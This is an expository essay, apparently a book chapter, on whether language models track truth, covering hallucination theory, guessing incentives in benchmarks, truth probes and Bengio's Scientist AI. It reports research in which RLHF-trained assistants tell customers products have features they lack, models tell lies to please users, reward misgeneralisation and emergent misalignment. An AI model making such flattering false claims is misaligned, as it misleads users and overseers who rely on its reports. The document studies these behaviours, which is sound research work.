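Pretraining has only one objective, but it applies to texts on almost every subject. As the example of the popular mistake showed, its penalty can favour a model that repeats a falsehood, and the best predictor is the one whose probabilities match the text exactly. Suppose that 70 percent of the sentences on some subject assert a falsehood and the other 30 percent deny it. If a model gives the falsehood a probability of q, its average penalty is

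L(q) = −(0.7 log₂ q + 0.3 log₂(1 − q))

This is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), or q = 0.7. The formula does not depend on whether the sentence is true. If the facts were different but people wrote the same sentences, the best predictor would still give 0.7, so its output fails Nozick's sensitivity condition.

Theorists can study the errors of language models without mentioning truth. *Innovation* (2026) describes Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's mathematical framework, in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents might contain. By this definition, a mistake in Wikipedia would count as a fact, and a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia.

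The computer scientist Murray Shanahan concluded in 2022 that the mechanisms inside a basic language model cannot themselves be sensitive to truth, because the model only works out which words are likely to follow which. This looks like the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. Levinstein and Herrmann answer the argument with the example of an investor who may care only about profit but needs beliefs about companies to make money. They don't claim that a model must likewise track the truth to predict text. Because other theorists have modelled environments in which learning about the world isn't worth the effort, Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether language models have beliefs as largely an empirical question.

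### Why truth can help prediction

Distinguishing true statements from false ones helps a model predict text only if the two tend to be followed by different text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues suggest a truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A writer who says that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

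They tested the idea on a small artificial language. Each training example consisted of a subject and an attribute followed by another subject and attribute, much like "The capital city of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". In 99 percent of examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A network that can tell from the first pair which kind of example it is reading will predict the last attribute better. When there are many possible attributes, the saving is close to

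H(0.99) = −(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits

per example, the same as the uncertainty about each digit on Shannon's noisy line. If half the examples were false, the saving would be a full bit.

The networks, which had only one layer, learned in two stages. Within about 1,000 batches of examples, they had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them even after a false first pair. A probe could separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At about that time, the networks also began to give the correct attribute a lower probability when the first pair was false.

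The researchers also explained how this worked. When a subject and its attribute match, their contributions to the activations partly cancel, which leaves a shorter vector than a mismatch does. A later step scales all vectors to the same length, which amplifies whatever else the shorter vector contains, including the memorised answer to the second question. The network therefore predicts that answer with high confidence after a true statement and with low confidence after a false one. Its training examples had no labels marking them as true or false.

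Ravfogel and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour in Llama-3-8B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. The model gave the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Shifting its activations in the direction that separated true sentences from false ones raised the probability, even when the preceding sentences were false.

Their evidence that ordinary writing has this pattern is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, 2.1 percent of the events that annotators classified with certainty were "certain-false", and two events from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as expected by chance. But annotations of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened. A true report that a storm did not reach the coast would contain a certain-false event, so the figures show that denials cluster, not that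 false claims do.

The artificial language also has a limitation, which Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. The true attribute is simply the one that usually accompanies the subject. If 70 percent of the examples had repeated the same mistake, the network would have learned to treat the mistake as true. The experiment shows that text prediction can produce a state that distinguishes what fits most of the text from what doesn't. This state tracks the truth only if the text does. After a false statement, the network also uses this state to give *less* accurate answers, because one false statement in the training text makes another more likely.

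### Facts that appear only once

A predictor can produce falsehoods even if all its training data is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by comparing the task of producing only valid statements with the task of sorting given statements into valid ones and errors. Any model that can produce statements can also sort them, by accepting those it gives a probability above some threshold. Apart from small corrections, the proportion of errors among the statements a model produces is at least twice its error rate at sorting, so a model that sorts badly must also produce errors.

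Some facts can't be sorted well because they follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who found that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of how often the next one will be new. If a fifth of the plants in a survey belong to species recorded only once, about a fifth of the next plants will belong to species not yet recorded. Likewise, the model will often have to give a birthday that wasn't in its training text, and 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong.

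In full, the bound for birthdays is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s = 0.2 and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 0.18 − δ. With 10,000 examples the third term alone is about 0.9, so the bound is informative only for very large collections of text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that could reduce its penalty by scaling its probabilities up or down would learn to do so.

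The bound applies to models that match their training text closely. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that gave answers from a stored list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be very bad at predicting text. Pretraining therefore produces answers that track the truth in some cases and not in others. If Einstein had been born on another day, the model would probably have given a different answer about his birthday, which many texts mention, but its answer about an unknown person's birthday would have been the same whatever the date.

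### Rewards for guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model taking such a test is in the same position as Sosa's quiz contestant, and developers who select models by their scores will select ones that are good at guessing.

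They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60 percent sure would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, so it does better to say that it doesn't know. Under ordinary scoring, it would expect to gain 0.6.

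This rule rewards something close to what Sosa calls judgment, an attempt to answer only if the answer is likely to be right. A defender of the continuity view can point out that producing this takes only a change in the scoring, not a different kind of system. But Sosa requires an attempt to be right, and a model could follow the rule without attempting anything.

### Training on human ratings

Training on human ratings can make the problem worse, because a pleasant answer is often not the true one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Machine Bullshit*, using 1,200 scenarios set in an imaginary online shop. In each, a customer asks whether a product has some feature, and the assistant can see product data that the customer can't. The researchers varied whether the data listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or left it out. They compared Llama-3-8B before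 and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that earn high ratings. Here the ratings reflected the customer's immediate satisfaction.

| What the product data showed | Assistant said the product had the feature, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

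In Roush's terms, the training improved adherence, since the assistant confirmed more of the features that were present. But sensitivity fell sharply. The assistant refrained from claiming an absent feature 88.2 percent of the time before the training and 32.1 percent afterwards. A test that used only products with the right features would have shown an improvement.

The researchers also wanted to know whether the model had lost track of the facts or had merely stopped reporting them. They estimated its internal belief in each claim from the probabilities it gave to the answers to a multiple-choice question, then calculated what they call the Bullshit Index:

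BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether it asserts that statement. The index is near 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs and near 1 if the two are unrelated. A consistent liar would also score near 0, because the formula deliberately ignores the sign of r to reflect Frankfurt's point that a liar has to pay attention to the truth. The index rose by 0.285 after the training, while the model's estimated beliefs changed much less than its claims. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly stopped being committed to reporting the truth, rather than become confused about it.

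This is good evidence that training can separate what a model says from what its internal states indicate. It is weaker evidence about belief, because the researchers inferred beliefs from another kind of answer. They also studied two fairly small models and a reward that depended only on immediate satisfaction. Developers can choose better rewards. In *RLHS*, another 2025 paper, some of the same researchers asked for ratings only after showing the evaluator a simulation of what happened next, such as the customer discovering that the television lacked the feature. DeVilling is right that ratings can favour confident falsehoods, but how much they do depends on what the rater knows at the time.

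### Answers that a program can check

Raters often can't check whether an answer is true, or lack the time or money to do so. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) prove that a reward can't teach a model to distinguish two cases if the supervisor rewards the same answer equally in both. Suppose someone asks what a Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, the model should report its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the model should say so. But a supervisor without the time or money to check will give a plausible answer the same reward either way. Mason and Anand apply the result to systems already in use, where time and money limit checking, and not to the more careful preparation of training data.

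Asking a model how sure it is may not help. Mason and Anand tested models from four families and found that they usually stated more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. In pairs of one correct answer and one fabrication, stated confidence favoured the correct answer only 28 to 36 percent of the time, while a measure based on the probabilities the models gave to individual tokens favoured it about 76 percent of the time. As in the shop experiment, the models' internal states carried more information about accuracy than their words did.

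For some tasks a program can check every answer, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A hurried human rater might reward a persuasive wrong answer, but the program would not. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming. Kalai and colleagues report that when an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, was asked how many times D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. R1 spelled the word out, went through it letter by letter, and found the single D. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because R1 also writes out much longer reasoning.

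A program trained on a checkable reward can still learn the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a program that learned a video game in which it was rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but it hadn't distinguished between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

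Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an artificial weather reporter answers questions about the weather using measurements of temperature, rain and wind. One system might give its own best estimate, while another might predict which answer its developers would mark as correct. When the developers mark correctly, both systems give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They differ only on questions where the developers would be wrong, and no such question occurs in training. Therefore no method that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour can *guarantee* an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect.

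This is a new form of the disjunction problem, since perfect feedback doesn't determine whether a system reports the facts or what its developers would accept. But the theorem rules out only a guarantee that the system reports the facts. Developers may still have good reason to think one kind of system is more likely than the other, and they may be able to tell which kind they have by examining its internal states.

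### Bengio's "Scientist AI"

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the research organisation LawZero, proposes to change what a model predicts. Ordinary pretraining treats a sentence the same way whether it reports a fact or somebody's claim. LawZero's system, Scientist AI, would learn from data that make the difference explicit. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* contrasts "Newton has an apple" with "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio explains that a proven theorem would appear as a plain statement, while a tweet, or even a claim in a scientific paper, would appear as something that someone wrote.

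The system would then treat the facts as hidden causes that help to explain why people said what they did. Take ten independent writers, seven of whom assert a certain claim and three of whom deny it. Suppose the system has learned that 99 percent of writers assert claims of this kind when they are true, and that 70 percent still assert them when they are false, because an old textbook contains the mistake. The probability of the seven assertions and three denials, in a given order, is

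0.99⁷ × 0.01³ ≈ 0.0000009 if the claim is true

0.7⁷ × 0.3³ ≈ 0.0022 if the claim is false

The second figure is about 2,400 times larger. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false at the start, the probability that it is true is now about 0.0004. The system should still give a probability of 0.7 that the next writer will assert the claim. An ordinary text predictor only has to produce the 0.7, whereas users of Scientist AI could ask for either number.

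The result depends on what the system has learned about writers. If it assumed that the ten writers were equally likely to assert the claim whether or not it was true, it would learn nothing about the claim from their statements. It therefore has to learn when people are reliable from data that the developers know to be true, such as measurements and proofs. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the system could be wrong because of too little data or bad starting assumptions. By "honest" they mean that its answers are calibrated and depend only on the data and those assumptions, not on what the answers would bring about. Training would not reward the system for any effect of its predictions, such as a satisfied customer, so it would not create the incentive that caused the damage in the imaginary shop.

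Nobody has yet shown that the whole method works. Bengio and colleagues state what the data-labeling step must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. If the method works, it will support the view that truth-tracking depends on a system's relation to the world. The system would still be a neural network that learns to assign probabilities, but some of those probabilities would now be about the world instead of what people write about it.

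Friedl and colleagues say that their theorem also applies to Scientist AI. A network might learn to predict which statements its developers would *label* as facts, and its predictions would match the truth wherever the labels were right. Bengio and colleagues prove that, given certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. That result concerns harm, and their case for accuracy needs further assumptions, including that the pattern of evidence gives factual statements their intended meaning. A defender of the function view would want to know what in the training makes a statement in the factual format mean that something is so, and not merely that the developers would say it is.

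## Do language models contain a state that works as a representation of truth?

Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on a system's behaviour can't guarantee honesty, but researchers might still recognise an honest system by examining its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a practical reason for examining them. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if the first happens and a dollar if the second does. Nobody can pay a language model, and it is unclear whether a model would care about the money. But researchers can read every number inside a model, change any of them and run it again from the same starting point, which they can't do with a brain.

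Researchers are looking for an internal state that distinguishes true statements from false ones and helps determine what a language model writes. Such a state would be evidence about the model's inner process. It would also be evidence about the model's relation to the world if it varied with the facts and not just with what people say about them.

### How a truth probe works

Researchers start with a set of short statements, half of them true, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They run each statement through the model and record the activations at the last token, often the full stop, because by then the model has been able to combine information from the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer gives a list of 4,096 numbers. The usual probe assigns a weight to each number, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total into a probability:

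P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(h − m)))

Here h is the statement's activations, m is the average activations over the training statements, and w is the weights. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call it a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, so m is (2, 1). A simple choice for w is the difference between the two averages, (2, 0). For a new statement with activations (2.5, 4), the weighted total is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1, and the probability is 0.73. The second activation has no effect because its average was the same for true and false statements.

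The probe learns whatever distinguishes the two groups of statements, which may not be truth. Researchers need statements that everyone agrees are true or false, and the true ones are usually also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most people in the West. They may also be more probable text. A state that marked any of these properties would pass the same test as a state that marked truth, which is the disjunction problem again.

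### The first probes

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network, or probe, to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations, and it did so with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the test included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but no negations. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even if the probe had trained on other negated sentences. A probe that detected only whether "penguins" and "fly" usually go together would fail in this way, because adding "not" reverses the truth of the sentence without changing the association between the words.

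Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to do without labels. As Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, explain, the method uses pairs made up of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, its penalty for the pair is

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + (min(p⁺, p⁻))²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes a probe that assigns 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give a penalty of 0.0025, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. But a probe that detected what most Westerners believe would have an equally low penalty, since they generally believe one statement of each pair and not the other. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues later proved that for any probe of this type, there is another that detects an arbitrary feature and has exactly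 the same penalty.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) found a truth direction by subtracting a model's average activation for false statements from its average for true ones. They used simple, uncontroversial statements, and probes trained on one set generally worked on the others. They also asked a model whether a statement was true or false and shifted its activations along the truth direction while it processed the statement. Shifting the activations for a false statement towards the true side raised the probability that the model would answer "True".

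This experiment answers a worry about probes that the two reporters raised. A classifier works equally well whether a state marks true statements as true or as false, but an intervention shows which way the model uses it. The intervention doesn't show whether the state marks truth or something that usually accompanies truth, such as popular acceptance. Marks and Tegmark also found that affirmative and negative statements about cities could have different truth directions, which makes it harder to claim that a model has a single representation of truth.

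### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that no single test can identify a belief. They propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Testers have to choose the questions carefully, just as someone learning to understand a foreign speaker would start with whether it is raining and not with monetary policy. Accuracy isn't enough to show that the state represents truth, because many other properties coincide with truth on settled questions. Tests of accuracy also have to leave out disputed questions, which are often the ones where people most want to know what a model represents.

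A probe's readings are coherent if they are logically consistent with each other. The probe should give nearly the same probability to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a low probability to the negation of anything it rates highly. Researchers can check this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities the probe gives to the two options should add up to one. Coherence is a weak test on its own because the statements that are true in an imaginary world are also consistent with each other.

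Uniformity requires the same state to mark truth in different subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about numbers. Researchers could then use such a probe on questions whose answers they don't know. But uniformity alone doesn't show that a state represents truth, because a state that marked the word "not" would also be the same in every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion is partly a matter of convenience, since a model might track the truth in a piecemeal way that a simple probe couldn't detect.

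Use requires the model to rely on the state in producing its output. Suppose a model knows that umbrellas keep people dry and recommends one for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its activations for that fact towards falsity and the model recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using the fact. Use is hard to test more generally because true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker, yet the two produce very different outputs. Many states that have nothing to do with truth, such as those for singular and plural, also affect a model's output.

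The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a further criterion for representations in language models, that they should be able to misrepresent. Herrmann and Levinstein think this is redundant for truth, because a model that represents truth could assign a statement the wrong truth value. A defender of the function view would object that a state can assign the wrong truth value only if it already means that the statement is true, and that the four criteria don't explain how it came to mean that.

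### Accuracy and uniformity

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models on all four criteria. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training the probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were especially good for individual attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Mendozza and Søgaard think the results fit functionalist accounts, which identify a belief by the role it plays.

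*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier with similarly high accuracy. It used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to sort unambiguous statements into true and false, and was right 94 percent of the time. This means a model's false answers don't always come from an inability to distinguish true statements from false ones.

Results on uniformity are more mixed, partly because they depend on where in the network researchers look. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements about cities and sums at every layer of four models. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared five kinds of truth in the larger Llama-3.3-70B and also included lies that a model told to please a user who claimed expertise and had stated a wrong answer. Both groups scored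 a probe by the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round.

| What the probe was trained on | What it was tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", layers 4 to 10 | The same kind of statement with "not" | About 0 |
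| Sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, layer 25 | Statements about cities, with and without "not" | 0.96 |
| Statements that count cities in a list of two, layer 25 | Statements that count cities in a list of five | 0.57 |
| Any one of five kinds of truth | Lies told to please a user | About 0.55 |

The first result explains why negation causes problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, the early layers mainly represent whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, and a direction that separates true from false sentences of both kinds appears only in the middle layers. Researchers who each probed a single layer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on which layer they chose.

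The second result is the best evidence here that probes detect more than popular opinion. The same direction separated correct from incorrect calculations and true from false statements about cities. Few people have written anything about 73 × 58, and the incorrect answers were off by no more than ten, so a probe could hardly have sorted the calculations by how often people assert them.

A probe trained on lists of five cities scored 0.82 on other lists of five, so despite the failure on longer lists, the activations did carry information about whether the count was right. But that information lay in a different direction from the one for lists of two. For sums with two or three operations, true and false statements were hard to separate. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer these questions, so in some cases there may have been no correct assessment for a probe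 to find. Their largest model had only nine billion weights, and larger models may do better.

Ying and colleagues propose that a model has a spectrum of truth directions, from very general ones to ones that work for a single subject. A probe trained on any one of their five kinds of truth (definition, experience, logic, ethics and fiction) worked well on the other four. A probe trained on all their data, including the lies told to please users, worked well everywhere, so a general direction exists even though training on one kind of statement doesn't find it.

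The probes' success with fiction makes the results harder to interpret. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is correct about *The Lord of the Rings*, but it never happened. If the same direction marks both this sentence and facts about boiling water, it may represent whether a statement fits the relevant body of text, and writing about the real world may be only one such body. A defender of the probes could answer that the sentence is naturally read as shorthand for a true claim about the novel. To decide between these readings, researchers would need to test sentences whose truth differs between the novel and the world, and make clear which one the speaker is talking about.

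Ying and colleagues similarly asked a model to play a dishonest person, then gave it true and false statements. They counted the false statements as honest because the user had asked for falsehoods. A probe that followed the literal truth would have scored near 0, and one that followed what the user expected would have scored near 1. The actual score was about 0.55, so probes trained on ordinary truths didn't consistently follow either the literal truth or the user's expectations.

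### Coherence and the effect of context

Unrelated sentences placed before a statement can change a probe's reading of whether it is true, even though they don't change its truth. Schouten and colleagues gave models grade-school science questions, such as when New York has its shortest period of daylight, each with a proposed answer. Sometimes they put relevant facts first, for example that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. For one probe on Llama2-7b, the average probability that an answer was correct rose from 0.50 to 0.78 when the facts supported the answer, and fell to 0.24 when they contradicted it.

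This is how a representation of truth should respond to evidence. But random characters in place of the facts changed the probe's reading by about as much, on average, as the facts did, and unrelated sentences had 0.9 times the effect. The probe had been trained on answers with no facts before them. When Schouten and colleagues trained it on answers with facts, irrelevant material had a little over half the effect of relevant material, so some of the problem lay in the probe rather than the model. Even so, a representation that shifted that much in response to irrelevant text would not track the truth very well.

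*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) traces some of the errors to how researchers build probes. Most probes can output only "true" or "false", so they cannot show when a model has not learned whether a statement is true. For example, "Bissau is in Congo" is false, but the name Bissau may be missing from a model's training data. If a probe then outputs "false", it may be repeating the researchers' labels rather than reflecting anything the model has learned.

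Their own method allows a third answer, "neither", and uses every token instead of only the last. They tested it on 16 models, using statements about real cities, drugs and words and about invented ones, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The models' activations did not encode truth and falsity as exact opposites, and a third signal marked the invented cases. This signal might be something like suspended judgment, or it might only register that "Staakess" is an unfamiliar string of letters. Either could help a model answer "I don't know", but only suspended judgment would be an attitude toward what the sentence says.

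With a similar three-way probe, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured how well a model's beliefs hold up alongside its other beliefs. A model may rate "Oslo is in Norway" as highly as "Paris is in France" and yet find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible too, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. For a claim p that the probe classes as believed, they define

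stability of p = share of other claims x for which P(p given x) > t

The other claims are all those the probe doesn't class as disbelieved, and t is the lowest probability of truth it gives to any believed claim. To estimate P(p given x), the researchers run a sentence of the form "Given x, p" through the model and apply a probe to it. A belief's stability is the share of other claims given which its probability stays above t, so a belief that stays above t for 880 out of 1,000 claims has a stability of 0.88. Across 12 models with between 3 and 72 billion weights, average stability was typically 0.88 for beliefs about the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words.

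For every model and subject, at most 0.21 percent of the pairs of claims had exactly coherent probabilities, that is, ones that satisfied all the rules of the researchers' three-valued logic. Most were close to coherent, typically needing an adjustment of 1.5 percentage points for cities and about five or six for medicines and words. People's degrees of belief aren't perfectly coherent either, so how far the probabilities are from coherence matters more than whether they reach it exactly.

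Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs that a model held equally strongly but that differed in stability, and had a simulated user challenge the model three times about each. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The effects were typically between one and three percentage points, and in 24 combinations the 95 percent confidence interval included zero. Stability therefore seems to predict behaviour, but only weakly.

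Stability is closer to adherence than to sensitivity. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is perfectly stable. Dies and colleagues point out that a model's mistaken judgment would likewise score very highly if it survived all counterevidence. A truth-tracking belief should survive irrelevant information but give way to good evidence against it, and this measure does not distinguish between the two.

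### Use

Schouten and colleagues also found evidence that models use these states to draw conclusions. They shifted Llama2-13b's activations for a premise towards falsity without changing the wording. The probe's reading then fell by up to about ten percentage points for a conclusion that followed from the premise, and rose for one that the premise contradicted. A state that merely recorded the final result of the model's processing would not have changed the readings for later sentences.

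Ying and colleagues got a more puzzling result when they shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations in different directions as it answered 1,024 factual questions. Most directions that worked for a single subject raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one, by about 5 percent on average. The most general direction lowered these odds by about 7 percent. They suggest that a general direction may be a mixture of specific ones that helps an observer detect falsehoods but plays no part in how the model produces its answers.

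That possibility matters because the four criteria are supposed to apply to one state. In this experiment, the direction that best met the criterion of uniformity did worse on the criterion of use than most of the specific directions. The experiment covered only one small model and questions of fact. The training data for the general direction also included lies told to please users, and the direction specific to those lies did even more harm. Still, a researcher who finds one uniform direction and another that affects answers has not yet found a belief-like state that meets both criteria.

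Role-play offers another way to test use, because it separates what a model asserts from what it might represent as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B to answer as historical figures. Their Charles Darwin, for example, should accept that light travels through a substance called the aether, as physicists of his time did. The trained model stayed in character in 98.4 percent of its answers about who it was. But its activations for the characters' false beliefs moved by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. When a user challenged these beliefs, the model defended them only 14.2 percent of the time.

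Some other kinds of training had a larger effect. The researchers also studied emergent misalignment, in which models become broadly malicious after training on harmful examples. In the Llama model, false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities moved 0.28 towards truth on the probe. The model defended the test claims 56 percent of the time and reasoned consistently with them 82 percent of the time. The probe therefore distinguishes between two kinds of training that both make a model assert falsehoods, and the model's behaviour when challenged matches the probe's results.

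This bears on the view that belief aims at truth, because the trainee accountant's assumption differed from a belief in much the same way. Someone like Velleman, who locates the difference in how the mind regulates the two states, could take these results as a sign that a model has a state more like belief than assumption. Sturgeon and colleagues are more cautious, using "belief" as shorthand and accepting that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. One of their figures supports this caution. After the role-play training, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, but the training accounted for only 0.05 of that. These discredited theories therefore seem to have scored well above ordinary falsehoods before the training, perhaps because so many old books assert them.

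### Mácha's objection

Mácha (2026) argues in *Language Without Propositions* that language models have no internal representation of truth. A proposition is the content of a sentence, and differently worded sentences can express the same one. Only propositions and the sentences that express them can be true or false, and Mácha holds that a model represents meaning only at the level of tokens. A model's text would therefore put together things that tend to go together, whether or not they do in a given case.

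Mácha distinguishes this "truth representation problem" from a "truth source problem", which is that the training text doesn't reliably mark what is true. Solving one would not solve the other. A model trained only on true sentences could still combine their parts into falsehoods, which would explain why models produce confident claims that appear nowhere in their training text. Mácha also thinks a model differs from Frankfurt's bullshitter, because the bullshitter understands truth and could choose to respect it, while a model has no concept of truth to disregard.

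Invented claims are weaker evidence than they seem that language models lack a representation of truth. Kalai and colleagues' result about birthdays gives another explanation, since a system that represented propositions perfectly would still not know a stranger's birthday, and ordinary scoring rewards it for guessing. In the imaginary shop, training increased false claims much more than it changed the model's estimated beliefs. A model that makes false claims may therefore have a representation of truth and not use it.

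The probes count more directly against the objection. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" share almost all their tokens, but from the middle layers onwards a single direction in the model's activations separates such true and false statements. Shifting activations along such directions changes the model's answers and the probe readings for related conclusions. These effects depend on what whole sentences say, so models can't be representing meaning only token by token.

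A weaker version of the objection still holds. If a model represented the proposition that Paris is in France, the representation should stay much the same when the wording or surrounding text changes. Schouten and colleagues found that nonsense could shift it, and Poulis and colleagues found that first asking "Is the following correct?" could make the truth direction for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original. Models seem to have something that distinguishes true sentences from false ones, but not the stable, reusable propositions that philosophers describe.

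Mácha proposes building propositions into language models by giving simple ones, such as that Paris is the capital of France, their own vectors in the model's basic layer. The philosopher David Chalmers instead looks for propositions in the middle layers of existing models, which Mácha considers too unstable because post-training can alter them. The results partly support both. Truth first separates cleanly from wording in the middle layers, but Ying and colleagues found that post-training changes the arrangement. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 at detecting lies told to please a user in the pretrained Llama-70B, but only 0.62 in the version trained to chat. Mácha would also have to explain what makes a vector for a false proposition false, which is the question that theories of function try to answer.

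### What the positions can claim

On the continuity view, truth-tracking requires little more than an accurate, coherent state that the model uses. The state must also be one that would have been different if the facts had been different, and the two identical networks showed that we can't determine this from activations alone. The state would probably have been different if Paris were somewhere else, as with Einstein's birthday, but probably not if the facts were different about something almost everyone gets wrong. Tests built from undisputed facts can't distinguish these cases, so the most useful tests for the continuity view would use statements on which popular opinion is wrong but other evidence in the training text is right.

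The function view also requires that training preserved the state *because* it distinguished true statements from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues observed this in a small network, where the state improved prediction. In large models, the interventions establish that the state now affects the output, which makes it more likely that training preserved it for that reason. Researchers could test this further by following a model through training and checking whether the state appears when it starts to reduce the training penalty. If it does, the state could misrepresent a statement, and the model's mistakes would be more than cases where the state fails to correlate with truth.

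Sellars would not conclude from such a state that a model knows anything. The state resembles the child's reliable habit of saying "green", which becomes knowledge only when the child can say why the habit deserves trust. The experiment in which altering a premise changed the reading for its conclusion comes closer to meeting Brandom's requirement that concepts have consequences. But Brandom would also require the model to have undertaken a commitment that others could hold it to, and its activations don't show whether it has.

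It would not persuade Searle either, because he could do the probe's calculations by hand without knowing what a Chinese sentence was about.

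## Can an artificial system find and correct its own errors?

Probes and interventions show what a model has retained from its training, but people also get things right by checking again. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, treats the ability to do this as a condition of belief. Suppose Alice asks her friend Bob and a simple question-answering program which country is south of Rwanda, and both correctly answer Burundi. If Alice doubts the answer, Bob can consult a map, ask an expert or argue the point. The program, a language model with software that passes it questions, can do none of these things. Shanahan concludes that it has no beliefs in the full sense, because a system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them in light of evidence from the world.

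The condition applies to the whole system, not to each belief separately. This is sensible because people have beliefs about events that nobody can observe now, such as Caesar crossing the Rubicon.

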